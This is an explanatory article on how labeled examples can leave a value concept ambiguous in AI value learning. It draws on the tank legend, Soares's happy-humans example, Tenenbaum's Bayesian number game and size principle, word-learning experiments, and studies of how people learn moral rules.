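# Detecting when labeled examples leave a value concept undecided

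## What does it mean for labeled examples to leave a value concept undecided?

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to have machines learn what people want from evidence, because nobody can write it all down as rules. The simplest kind of evidence is a labeled example, which is a case (an object, action, or outcome) paired with a person's verdict on it, such as "good" or "not allowed". The verdicts are based on a value concept, the distinction the person is trying to convey between what they value or permit and what they don't. The machine receives only the labeled examples, and has to infer the distinction from them and apply it to cases that nobody has labeled.

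A finite set of labels fits more than one distinction. Each candidate distinction is a hypothesis, treated as the set of cases it covers, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses a given learner can consider. When two hypotheses match every label but disagree about some other case, the examples underdetermine the concept. Underdetermination is very common and mostly harmless. The concern is ambiguity, where at least two of the fitting hypotheses could plausibly be what the labeler meant. A learner that detects ambiguity could send the labeler a query, which is a question chosen to tell the hypotheses apart, or it could defer by handing the case to a person instead of deciding it. Otherwise it will settle on one hypothesis, usually without any outward sign that another was plausible.

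### Tanks and happy humans

The usual illustration is a story about tanks, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart Dreyfus put into print in 1992. The army wants a neural network that can spot tanks half hidden among trees. It trains one on photographs of woods with tanks and of the same woods without them. The network does very well, even on photographs from the same two batches that it wasn't trained on, but it fails completely on a fresh set. The photographer had shot the tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

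| Picture | Label in the training set | Verdict if the concept is "contains a tank" | Verdict if the concept is "is bright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, sunny day | tank | tank | tank |
| Empty woods, cloudy day | no tank | no tank | no tank |
| Tank, cloudy day | (no example) | tank | no tank |
| Empty woods, sunny day | (no example) | no tank | tank |

No number of extra photographs of the first two kinds would help. The usual test on held-back data would not help either, because the held-back pictures are of the same two kinds.

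The story is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects the known versions, traces none of them to a primary source. The versions disagree on whose tanks they were, whether the scene was forest or desert, and whether the network had picked up on brightness, clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in their article, but Hubert Dreyfus left the word out when he retold it in a book the same year. The most likely origin is a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s and suggesting that the network being presented had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. There is no record that anyone confirmed this, and the team Fredkin probably heard was working with a filter that removes absolute brightness from an image.

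Some cases are better attested than the tank legend. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) retells the legend, with Soviet tanks against American ones, and adds an anecdote from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory learned to tell kinds of bugs apart on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it was relying on the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* cites an image classifier that recognized horses by copyright watermarks. It also argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger, because engineers now routinely brighten, darken, crop and flip training images at random, which makes overall brightness nearly useless as a cue. This works for brightness because engineers already knew it was irrelevant and built that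 knowledge into the images, so it doesn't help with a dimension that nobody thought of.

Values have many such dimensions. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a training set of real cases in which happy human beings are rated high and pointless human suffering is rated low. Every label is correct, but the simplest hypothesis that fits them may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value. A system that adopts this hypothesis may start building animatronic figures that imitate happiness. To rule it out, the training set would need to include a smiling machine with a low rating, but the point is so obvious that nobody would think to include one.

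A system that acts on the wrong value concept does more harm than a classifier that mislabels some photographs, because it searches for whatever scores highest. Soares pictures outcomes along three axes: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how large they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience falls in one small region, where the objects are about two meters tall and do matter. The highest counts are far outside that region, where the objects are tiny and have little moral worth. Searching for a high count therefore takes the system out of the region that supplied the labels and into one where the hypotheses that fit those labels disagree. Soares doubts that testing would catch this, since a dimension missing from the training set is likely to be missing from the test set too.

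### Some rival always fits

If the hypothesis space is unrestricted, a learner that lists every hypothesis fitting the labels and asks whenever two of them disagree will have to ask about every unlabeled case. Suppose 30 cases remain unlabeled. Any way of sorting them into "in" and "out" is compatible with the labels on the other cases, so 2³⁰ hypotheses fit, more than a billion. For each of the 30 cases, exactly half of those hypotheses include it and half leave it out.

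The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the same problem in the 1950s with an invented color word, "grue". A thing is grue if people examine it before a certain future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two make different predictions about the emeralds that miners will dig up after the date. Goodman argued that whether a color word's definition must mention a date depends on the words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is contrived. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

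More labels will never get rid of hypotheses like this, and nobody wants a system that asks whether happiness stops mattering in 2040. People reject such hypotheses without noticing. Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted this about the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which strictly have more than one answer, although most people share a sense of which is reasonable. The practical problem is to find the plausible rivals, which are few enough to ask about, among the astronomical number of hypotheses that fit the labels. Simplicity is an obvious filter, but it can't be the only one. In the happy-human example, the simplest hypothesis may well be wrong, and the reason to favor its rival comes from knowing something about what a person who chose those examples probably had in mind.

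### Doubts that resemble ambiguity

A learner can be unsure of a label even when it knows the right concept. This remaining uncertainty is label noise. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to the hypotheses "contains a tank" and "is bright". It will put the chance of "tank" at 50% for a photograph so badly smudged that either label is equally likely under both hypotheses. It will also assign 50% to a clear picture of a tank under cloud, because the label is "tank" under one hypothesis and "no tank" under the other. Labeling the clear picture would eliminate one of the hypotheses, while labeling the smudged one would teach the learner almost nothing about what the labeler means. Taylor and colleagues make the same distinction between uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct and uncertainty about the label given the correct hypothesis, and formal measures of uncertainty try to separate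 the two.

Novelty is easier to detect than ambiguity, but an input can have one without the other. A happy person on the Moon is unlike anything in Soares's training set, yet every plausible reading of the labels includes that person. An ambiguous input that looks familiar is more dangerous. A comment under the blog post *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes an AI with superhuman engineering skill that has seen millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of unacceptable ones and of things that aren't burritos. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside otherwise matches the acceptable ones, so a system that judges by overall resemblance will accept it. But no example contained such a robot, so no label bears on whether this burrito is acceptable. Taylor and colleagues regard their problem as very close to "robustness to distributional change" (behaving well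 when new data differ from the training data), which Dario Amodei and colleagues set out in 2016. The two problems overlap a lot, but an alarm for strange-looking inputs would alert the operators needlessly to the person on the Moon and might well miss the burrito.

Doubt about where a single concept's boundary lies is the easiest kind to mistake for ambiguity, because a learner can pursue it by asking sensible-looking questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has described what might happen if the tank classifier could ask the user to label new pictures. The learner probably settles on brightness first, because it is a very simple concept. It then asks about the cases it is least sure of, which are pictures of middling brightness. These could be fields of random pixels, since a concept based on brightness doesn't require trees or tanks. The user, who doesn't know what the learner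 is testing, correctly labels each one "not a tank", and the learner concludes that only quite sunny levels of light count. It has become more precise and more confident without asking about tanks. Yudkowsky wants a learner that notices when more than one plausible concept describes the boundary. A person looking through the same photographs might notice this and ask "tanks, or sunny days?", or produce a new picture that the two concepts would classify differently.

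All this holds only if the labeler meant something definite about the disputed case, and sometimes the labeler didn't. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Kaj Sotala (2016) recounts how American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After airplanes arrived, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Before air traffic, an ordinary trespass case fitted "everything above the land" and "the space up to some limited height" equally well, and nobody had seriously needed to choose between them. Querying the labeler about a case like that requires them to make a decision rather than supply information they already have.

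### From MIRI's agenda to the concept learning proposal

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, lists "ambiguity identification" among its technical problems. Given a training set and a model of the world, the system should find dimensions that the training data neglect, then generate queries that resemble earlier training cases but differ along a neglected dimension. Soares and Fallenstein were fairly hopeful about this, because they thought a system wouldn't need a detailed understanding of the human psyche to work out that people care more about whether the human-shaped things are human than about whether there is a breeze.

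In MIRI's *New report* (January 29, 2015), which announced his paper, Soares finds it easy to imagine a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. The training set leaves all three questions open, so a complete list of neglected dimensions would not be enough. Something would still have to rank them by how much people are likely to care. For that, the first version of the paper offered only the hope that some compact criterion might pick out the most likely or most surprising ambiguities.

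Sotala, then a research associate at MIRI, replied in an online discussion of the paper that the passage basically raised the question of how humans learn concepts, and that ambiguity identification was one of the classic questions in that field. Sotala quoted *How to Grow a Mind*, a 2011 review by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, on why a child who has seen three horses extends the word "horse" to all horses, and not to all animals or to all horses except Clydesdales. Part of the answer is the size principle, under which each new example shifts weight toward the smaller hypotheses that fit. Soares agreed. The paper now lists the study of how humans learn concepts from sparse data as one approach to the problem, citing Tenenbaum's review and Sotala's own work, and keeps the compact criterion as an alternative.

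The two problems may differ more than that exchange suggests. The child in the example settles on a meaning, whereas a system with a half-learned value concept should sometimes hold off on choosing one. A theory of how people settle on a meaning can still help if it assigns a degree of plausibility to each rival, because a learner could then detect that two of them were almost equally plausible. That doesn't imply that people notice when this happens.

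Sotala's "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", a paper for an AAAI-2015 workshop, starts from the premise that AI systems may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define explicitly, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*. Sotala reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms, and inferred that a machine built on similar criteria might arrive at similar concepts. In the comments under Sotala's *My new paper*, a reader compared this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it, and Sotala accepted the comparison. Pointing is ambiguous, because a finger aimed at the moon is also aimed at the night sky and at something round and bright. A machine that formed concepts as people do would at least have the same short list of possible meanings to choose from. Sotala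 later suggested that human values are themselves concepts, ones that group together situations in which people have received rewards.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus drew a much bleaker lesson from the tank example. They argued that a network will share people's sense of appropriate generalization only if it shares the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization. If they were right, no limited set of rules will be enough to make a network generalize as people do. Sotala partly agrees. The major challenges listed in Sotala's abstract include the embodied nature of human thought, evolutionary leftovers in cognition, the social nature of concepts and the need to compare a person's representations with a machine's. Sotala and the Dreyfuses disagree about how much of human concept learning an engineer can copy without copying the human, and only experiments can settle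 this. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, recommended $20,000 for Sotala to try, partly by applying deep learning to moral concepts.

Researchers have since made a similar argument. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed formally that a system that infers a person's values from behavior can go systematically wrong if it neglects the concepts that person is using. They proposed inferring both together, and in their experiments human participants did reason about the concepts behind another agent's intentional actions. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that people and machines must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values.

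By 2016 MIRI had moved the problem into machine learning. Taylor and colleagues listed it first among eight research topics, under the name "inductive ambiguity identification", and asked how to train systems to detect and report cases that the training data leave highly underdetermined, while querying the user only when necessary. They found several partial answers. A Bayesian classifier, which keeps probabilities over its hypotheses, would become unsure about the pictures it should be unsure about if it had a variable for how much light matters to the label, but finding the right variables is quite difficult in practice. Active learners request labels that rule out remaining hypotheses. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learners predict a label only where the remaining hypotheses agree, and their guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the right concept is in the hypothesis space.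 Each of these methods compares hypotheses that the learner already has. If a tank classifier has no hypothesis about tanks, it can't compare that hypothesis with one about brightness, and its queries will still be about brightness however carefully it tracks its uncertainty.

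## How do people settle on a concept after a few examples?

A learner that compares hypotheses needs a list of them and a way to weigh them. The theory of human concept learning that Sotala recommended to Soares provides both. Joshua Tenenbaum developed it in the late 1990s to explain how far people extend a concept beyond the examples they have seen. In *A Bayesian Framework for Concept Learning*, he also hoped it would lead to machines that learn from a user's examples the way another person would.

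The learner in this theory usually sees only positive examples, meaning cases labeled "yes". Children learn many words this way. Parents point at dogs and name them, but rarely point at something else and say it isn't a dog.

### The number game

Tenenbaum's simplest illustration is a guessing game. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) works through it in detail, and researchers have since given it to language models too. One player thinks of a rule that picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100, then reveals a few numbers that fit it. The other player says which other numbers probably fit. Suppose the first player reveals 16, then 4, then 2.

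The model starts with a hypothesis space of possible rules, such as "even numbers", "powers of 2", "multiples of 10" and "numbers from 10 to 20". Each hypothesis h has a prior, p(h), which is its plausibility before any number appears. "Even numbers" has a high prior because it is a familiar rule, while "powers of 2 except 32" has a very low one because hardly anyone would think of it unprompted.

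The examples eliminate every hypothesis that fails to cover them all. They also change the weights of the survivors, because the model assumes that the first player draws numbers at random from the concept. If the concept covers |h| numbers, each of them has a chance of 1/|h| of coming up, and a particular series X of n numbers has the likelihood

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Under the size principle, a hypothesis that covers fewer numbers gives each one a higher probability, and this advantage multiplies with every example. There are seven powers of 2 up to 100 (counting 1) and fifty even numbers, so 16 is 50/7, or about 7, times as likely under "powers of 2" as under "even numbers". For all three examples together, the ratio is (50/7)³, or about 364. All three are consistent with "even numbers", but someone drawing even numbers at random would probably have drawn at least one that isn't a power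 of 2, such as 6, 10 or 22.

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior to give the posterior:

p(h | X) = p(X | h) p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) p(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space, so the posteriors add up to 1. To predict whether a new number fits, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it, a step called hypothesis averaging.

A learner might consider only "powers of 2" and "even numbers", and start out thinking "even numbers" is five times as plausible.

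| Numbers revealed | Likelihood ratio, "powers of 2" to "even numbers" | Posterior of "powers of 2" | Chance that 10 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 17% | 83% |
| 16 | 7 | 59% | 41% |
| 16, 4 | 51 | 91% | 9% |
| 16, 4, 2 | 364 | 98.6% | 1.4% |

The 41% in the second row reflects uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, since each hypothesis gives a definite answer about 10. The model represents this uncertainty as a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree. A machine could use that spread to detect the uncertainty and ask about 10 before acting on a guess. After two more examples, it would have little left to ask.

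People's answers change in much the same way. After seeing only 16, they guess widely, since many numbers have some connection to it: 17 is close, 6 shares a digit, and 32 is another power of 2. Only a number like 99 has no obvious connection. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accept the other powers of 2 and reject almost everything else. To match these answers, Tenenbaum used 5,090 hypotheses, of which 40 were mathematical rules and 5,050 were intervals such as "10 to 20". The rules shared two thirds of the prior probability. If the intervals divide the remaining third equally, as in Murphy's simplified version, each rule starts with about 250 times the prior probability of each interval. The intervals still matter when no rule fits well. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the model favors nearby numbers, with the probability falling gradually with distance.

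Learners that skip a step can miss ambiguity. One that always adopts the smallest hypothesis that fits will conclude from 16 alone that the rule is "powers of 4". It will reject 8 with complete confidence, then switch to "powers of 2" with equal confidence when 8 turns up. Because it is never in doubt, it never has a reason to ask. A learner that uses the prior but keeps only its most probable hypothesis has the same defect.

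The prior matters too, because the size principle alone can favor an unnatural rule. "Powers of 2 except 32" covers six numbers and "powers of 2" covers seven, so after three examples that don't include 32, the size principle favors the rule with the exception by a factor of 1.6. A low prior on that rule easily outweighs this. After twenty such examples the factor is about 22, which seems right, since by then a person might also start to wonder whether 32 is excluded.

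Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*, tested the theory on a concept with no neat rule. Six people saw dots on a screen and learned that each dot was a randomly chosen example of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels. They guessed the rectangle that contained all the healthy levels, and did this 216 times with between 2 and 50 dots each time. They drew rectangles somewhat larger than the spread of the dots, leaving a wider margin when the dots were more spread out and a narrower one when there were more dots. A learner that adopts the smallest rectangle would leave no margin, and one that ignores the size principle would leave the same margin for 50 dots as for 2. The Bayesian model, with one adjustable number for the typical size of a rectangle, fitted the average answers very well, though six people is a small sample.

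### One Dalmatian or three

The best-known test of the size principle involves word learning. Somebody points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Hearing three more Dalmatians called feps rules out none of these meanings, but it makes "Dalmatian" seem much more likely. A learner that only eliminated hypotheses would not make this shift.

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of one or three objects with an invented name, then asked them to pick out the others with that name from 24 more photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students chose 76% of the objects that matched it at the everyday level (other kinds of dog) and 9% of those that matched only at the broad level (other animals). After three examples of the same narrow kind,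 such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% and 1%. They chose 91% of the everyday-level matches after seeing three different kinds of dog, and 87% of the broad-level matches after seeing three different animals.

Xu and Tenenbaum ran two further experiments, each with 36 children aged three and four. In the second, they named the single toy three times, so that both groups of children heard the word equally often. The children extended the word to 40% of the everyday matches after seeing one toy and to 6% after seeing three toys of the same narrow kind. This difference suggests that the children were keeping track of examples and not just of how often they heard a word with a dog in view.

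Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) offered a simpler explanation. When three Dalmatians sit side by side, their spots stand out and are easy to remember, so people generalize narrowly. They repeated the experiment with adults and found the same effect, but it reversed when they showed the three examples one at a time, for a second each.

| Experiment | Everyday-level matches chosen after one example | After several examples of one narrow kind |
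|---|---|---|
| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 76% | 16% |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children (each toy set named three times) | 40% | 6% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three examples together | 48% | 11% |
| Spencer and colleagues, three examples in turn | 31% | 53% |
| Spencer and colleagues, six examples in turn | 40% | 52% |

The last row was the most awkward for the Bayesian account, because six Dalmatians ought to be a far more suspicious coincidence than three.

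Later replications mostly found the effect again. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, used separate groups of online participants for the different conditions. They found the effect whether the examples appeared together or one at a time, and also when the three examples were identical. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, traced the opposite result from Spencer and colleagues to the order of the trials. They ran 12 experiments with 50 people each, varying the details that differed between the earlier studies, in many combinations. The effect was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, in the six experiments that began with single examples, and absent or slightly reversed in the six that began with three examples.

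Lewis and Frank suggest that participants who have just seen three chili peppers treat the single chili pepper on a later trial as a fourth, so they generalize narrowly in both conditions and the difference between the conditions disappears. Spencer and colleagues had checked for an order effect in two supplementary experiments and concluded that it was harmless. But the gap in those experiments was small, at 25% against 17% and 16% against 11%.

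Timing does seem to have some effect of its own. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalyzed Lewis and Frank's data using only the first block of trials, where order can't interfere. Seeing three examples instead of one narrowed people's choices a great deal, and seeing examples one at a time instead of together broadened them somewhat. The size principle doesn't explain the second result, because (1/|h|)ⁿ is the same either way. Caplan proposes that people build a meaning from the features they notice first, and revise it only when a later example fits badly. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated interacting populations of neurons. Their simulation fitted the results of Spencer and colleagues better than a Bayesian model did, but trial order had distorted those results.

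Xu and Tenenbaum's model is meant to describe which conclusions the evidence supports, whatever mental process reaches them. They never claimed that people carry out the calculation, and an engineer can use Bayes' rule in a machine even if no human brain does. But if Caplan is right, a person can settle on the meaning that a careful comparison would have favored without ever having had two meanings in mind. The model's broad posterior would then correspond to nothing in the person's mind.

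Children also depend on other clues more than the size principle suggests. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences*, taught invented words to 32 children aged three to five through simple remarks such as "I see a puziv!" Even when a word had been used only for Dalmatians, the children strongly preferred the meaning "dog". They settled on "Dalmatian" only when the other words they were learning marked contrasts at the same narrow level. In a second experiment with 20 children, a remark like "It's a kind of dog" was enough to lead some of them to the narrower meaning. Both clues hint at which distinction the speaker is drawing, and querying a labeler is a direct way to ask for the same information.

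### How the examples were chosen

The size principle assumes strong sampling, in which somebody draws the examples from the concept itself. Under weak sampling, the cases turn up regardless of the concept and are labeled afterward. Every hypothesis that fits the labels then has the same likelihood, whatever its size, so examples can eliminate hypotheses but can't change the relative weights of the rest. The learner in the number game would still give 10 an 83% chance of fitting the concept after seeing 16, 4 and 2, and more powers of 2 wouldn't change that.

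Tenenbaum considers weak sampling a natural model when the learner or a random process chooses the objects and a teacher labels them. Many training sets for machines come about this way, and queries work this way too. When the learner picks the case, a "yes" rules out the hypotheses that exclude it but gives no extra weight to the smaller hypotheses that remain.

Real examples often fall somewhere between the two. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, imagine somebody finding out how strong beer is. The first two beers are the same Australian lager, the third is a similar lager and the fourth is another Australian beer, all at about 4.5% alcohol. Four random draws from the world's beers would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong. But these four are so closely related that they may be worth only one or two, and a Belgian beer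 at 8.5% shouldn't come as a shock. Navarro and colleagues therefore give each example a probability θ of being strongly sampled:

p(x | h) = (1 − θ)/N + θ/|h|

Here x is an example that h covers and N is the number of all possible cases, which is 100 in the number game. Setting θ = 1 gives strong sampling, and θ = 0 gives weak sampling. For the two-hypothesis learner above, θ = 0.5 puts the chance that 10 fits at about 4% after all three examples, close to the 1.4% under strong sampling. With θ = 0.1 the chance is 35%. So two learners with the same hypotheses, priors and examples but different values of θ can disagree about whether anything is left to ask.

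In two experiments on simple one-dimensional concepts, Navarro and colleagues found that most participants generalized as if they assumed some mixture of strong and weak sampling. The mixture varied greatly from person to person and shifted with the pattern of the examples. Earlier studies had averaged over their participants, which hides such differences. The differences are also hard to see in a single set of answers, because a person who expects concepts to be narrow will generalize just like one who assumes strong sampling. Their answers diverge only as examples accumulate.

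A learner can infer more from examples chosen by a helpful teacher than from random ones. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths set out a model of this in 2014. The teacher favors the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner interprets the examples as the choices of such a teacher. The teacher's choices and the learner's inferences depend on each other, so the model calculates each in turn until the probabilities stop changing. Random draws from the even numbers would produce three powers of 2 about once in 580 tries. A teacher with even numbers in mind would almost never pick 16, 4 and 2, because the learner would conclude that the concept was powers of 2. Those three numbers are therefore stronger evidence for powers of 2 when a teacher picks them. A teacher can also mark out a rectangle with two dots at opposite corners, which would take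 a great many random dots.

Lewis and Frank cite two earlier sets of word-learning experiments, one of them their own, in which people narrowed their generalizations only when an informative teacher had chosen the examples. The size principle may therefore work in the laboratory partly because participants assume the experimenter is trying to tell them something.

A machine that learns values needs the right assumption about how the labeler came by the examples, because a wrong one can hide an ambiguity completely. In the tank photographs, "contains a tank" and "is bright" both fit the labels, but so does "contains a tank and is bright", which covers fewer pictures than either. Suppose that half of all possible tank pictures are bright. A learner that assumes strong sampling will then favor "contains a tank and is bright" over "contains a tank" by a factor of 2 for each photograph, and by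 more than a million to one after twenty. The brightness is a real coincidence, but the learner attributes it to the army's intentions when the cause was the weather. If the same learner assumed weak sampling, it would keep all three hypotheses and would have good reason to ask about a tank under cloud.

In the happy humans example, whether the size principle helps depends on which cases count toward the size of a hypothesis. If only things that exist count, "happy humans" and "human-shaped things proclaiming happiness" cover nearly the same cases, because there are few convincing animatronic figures, and the principle barely separates them. If everything a capable system could build counts, the second set is vastly larger, and strong sampling would overwhelmingly favor "happy humans," which is what the labeler meant. The labels don't determine which way to count, so the learner's designer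 has to decide.

### Who supplies the hypotheses

The main objection to the whole approach is that the modeler makes many such decisions, including the choice of hypothesis space and prior, and with enough freedom could reproduce almost any pattern of answers. Murphy acknowledges that the prior is controversial, since a child and a mathematics professor could draw different conclusions from the same numbers. But Murphy also thinks this sensitivity is useful. The prior brings in background knowledge about what the numbers represent. If 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400 are examples of an arithmetic rule, 400 probably fits and 1183 probably doesn't. If they are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 probably fits and 400 probably doesn't.

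Xu and Tenenbaum argue that every learner needs a restrictive prior. The size principle isn't enough when the hypothesis space is unrestricted. If every possible set of numbers is equally plausible at the start, the size principle favors the set containing only 16, 4 and 2, and hypothesis averaging still gives every other number a just under 50% chance of belonging to the concept.

They also based their hypotheses on people's judgments instead of inventing them. The students in the first experiment each rated the similarity of about 400 pairs of the objects, and a clustering procedure turned the ratings into a tree in which every cluster is a hypothesis. This answers part of the objection, but the students rated the pairs after the word-learning task and were told to attend to whatever had mattered to them in that task, so the ratings were not independent of the answers the model had to explain.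 Jenkins and colleagues also note that the model includes a bias toward everyday categories such as "dog", and that the strength of this bias is a free parameter set to match the data.

An engineer could collect similarity ratings for a value concept too, and later experiments on moral rules show how far the same approach carries over. But a tree built from ratings contains only distinctions among the objects someone thought to include. In the number game, "divisors of 16" also fits 16, 4 and 2, and it covers only five numbers. The two-hypothesis learner above leaves it out and so gives 32 a 100% chance of fitting. Adding "divisors of 16" with a tenth of the prior weight of "powers of 2" lowers that chance to 79%.

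## Do people learn moral rules the same way?

Children learn what is "not allowed" from evidence as limited as the evidence they get about words. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversations which found that parents rarely explained moral rules to young children. Their moral instruction was usually just "no!" or "don't!", without saying whom the rule covered or which similar acts were fine. Yet children as young as three have a fairly subtle understanding of rules.

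Since 2016, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and several co-authors have argued that people work out what examples of a moral rule leave open with the same kind of inference they use to conclude that a new word means "Dalmatian" after seeing it applied to three Dalmatians. If this is right, the Bayesian model of word learning also describes how people learn some value concepts. The experiments also examine what people conclude about an act that no rule mentions, a question the word-learning studies hardly addressed.

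### Causing harm and allowing it

Suppose a child knocks a pot of paint onto the carpet and a parent says this is against the rules. The rule might be act-based, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen. Or it might be consequence-based and forbid both, so the child must also catch a pot that somebody else has knocked over. Every violation of the act-based rule also violates the consequence-based one, so no number of spills caused by the child can rule out either rule.

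*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applies the size principle to nested rules like these. If there are twice as many ways to break the consequence-based rule, four spills favor the act-based rule by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. A parent with the consequence-based rule in mind would probably have complained at least once about something the child let happen.

In the experiments, participants saw sample violations of a rule and then judged new cases. When every sample was an action that caused a bad outcome, participants counted other such actions as violations, but not cases in which somebody failed to prevent a bad outcome. They counted those cases only when the samples included some. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes these results, though its author disagrees with Nichols about their significance for morality.

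May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* that the same reasoning covers the distinction between harm people intend and harm they only foresee. Suppose one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion. Another sets off the fire alarm, knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so if all the known violations are intentional, the size principle favors a rule against intentional harm only.

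As with words, the inference depends on strong sampling. An experimenter can arrange that, but parents react to what they notice, and a child who spills a pot is easier to notice than one who doesn't try to catch it. If children hear mostly about spills for that reason, the lack of other cases is poor evidence about the rule.

### Expecting new rules to resemble old ones

*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred that a rule was act-based from a single intentional violation. The size principle can't explain this unless the consequence-based rule covers far more cases than the act-based one. In the paint example, one spill favors the act-based rule by only 2 to 1, which leaves the consequence-based rule with a third of the probability. Participants must therefore have expected an act-based rule before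 they saw any examples.

This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols propose that people acquire it as an overhypothesis, the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for a belief about what a whole family of hypotheses is like. In Goodman's example, someone who has emptied several bags of marbles and found a single color in each will expect a new bag to hold only red marbles after drawing one red marble from it. In the same way, someone who has learned many act-based rules will conclude from a single violation that a new rule is act-based.

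Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience could change the expectation:

- In the first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade letting the outcome happen.
- The second study compared participants who had learned one consequence-based rule with others who had learned three. The second group was more likely to expect another.
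- In the third study, participants read examples of laws. Some of these laws punished only deliberate acts, while others punished accidents too, which lawyers call strict liability. People who had read about the strict laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

The experimenters changed people's prior by changing what they had learned beforehand, which partly answers the complaint that a modeler can choose whatever prior fits the data. An engineer could similarly change a system's prior by training it on many rules whose scope is already known.

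A strong overhypothesis can also hide an ambiguity. Suppose a learner expects 90% of rules to be act-based. After one spill, it will be 95% sure that the paint rule is act-based and will have little reason to ask. A learner with the same evidence that expects only 30% of rules to be act-based will be 46% sure, which leaves it almost undecided.

### Whom a rule covers

Many rules apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the register. Partington and colleagues call such rules parochial, and rules that cover everyone inclusive. The two are nested as before, since anyone who breaks the parochial version also breaks the inclusive one.

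The study tested 480 adults with a story about an island of roughly 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. In one version, Glerks made up 20% of the island, so 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles had ribbons. A video then labeled four ribboned Glerks "against the rule". Participants decided whether another ribboned Glerk was breaking the rule, then judged a ribboned Hibble, and finally a purple, spiky visitor who also wore a ribbon. For other participants, the violators' group made up 50%, 80% or all of the island.

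If the rule banned ribbons for everyone, four violators picked at random would all come from a 20% minority 0.16% of the time and from an 80% majority 41% of the time. The size principle therefore favors a parochial rule overwhelmingly when all four come from the minority, but only mildly when they all come from the majority. The table compares people's answers with those of a Bayesian learner that starts with no preference between the two rules.

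| Violators' group as a share of the island | Model's probability that the rule covers the other group | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Children who did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

The adults' answers moved in the direction the model predicts, but the adults judged the rule to be inclusive far more often than the model predicts.

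The 120 children were between five and eight, and age made a large difference. When the violators came from the 20% minority, seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 38% of their judgments, which is not reliably different from the adults' rate. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 66% of theirs. The younger children mostly applied the rule to everyone, regardless of group size. But when the experimenters asked them to state the rule in their own words, their answers showed some sensitivity to group size.

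Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favor of inclusive rules. They suggest that this could be another overhypothesis, that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. Without some prior of this kind, people could not infer an inclusive rule from violations in one group, because the size principle always favors the narrower rule.

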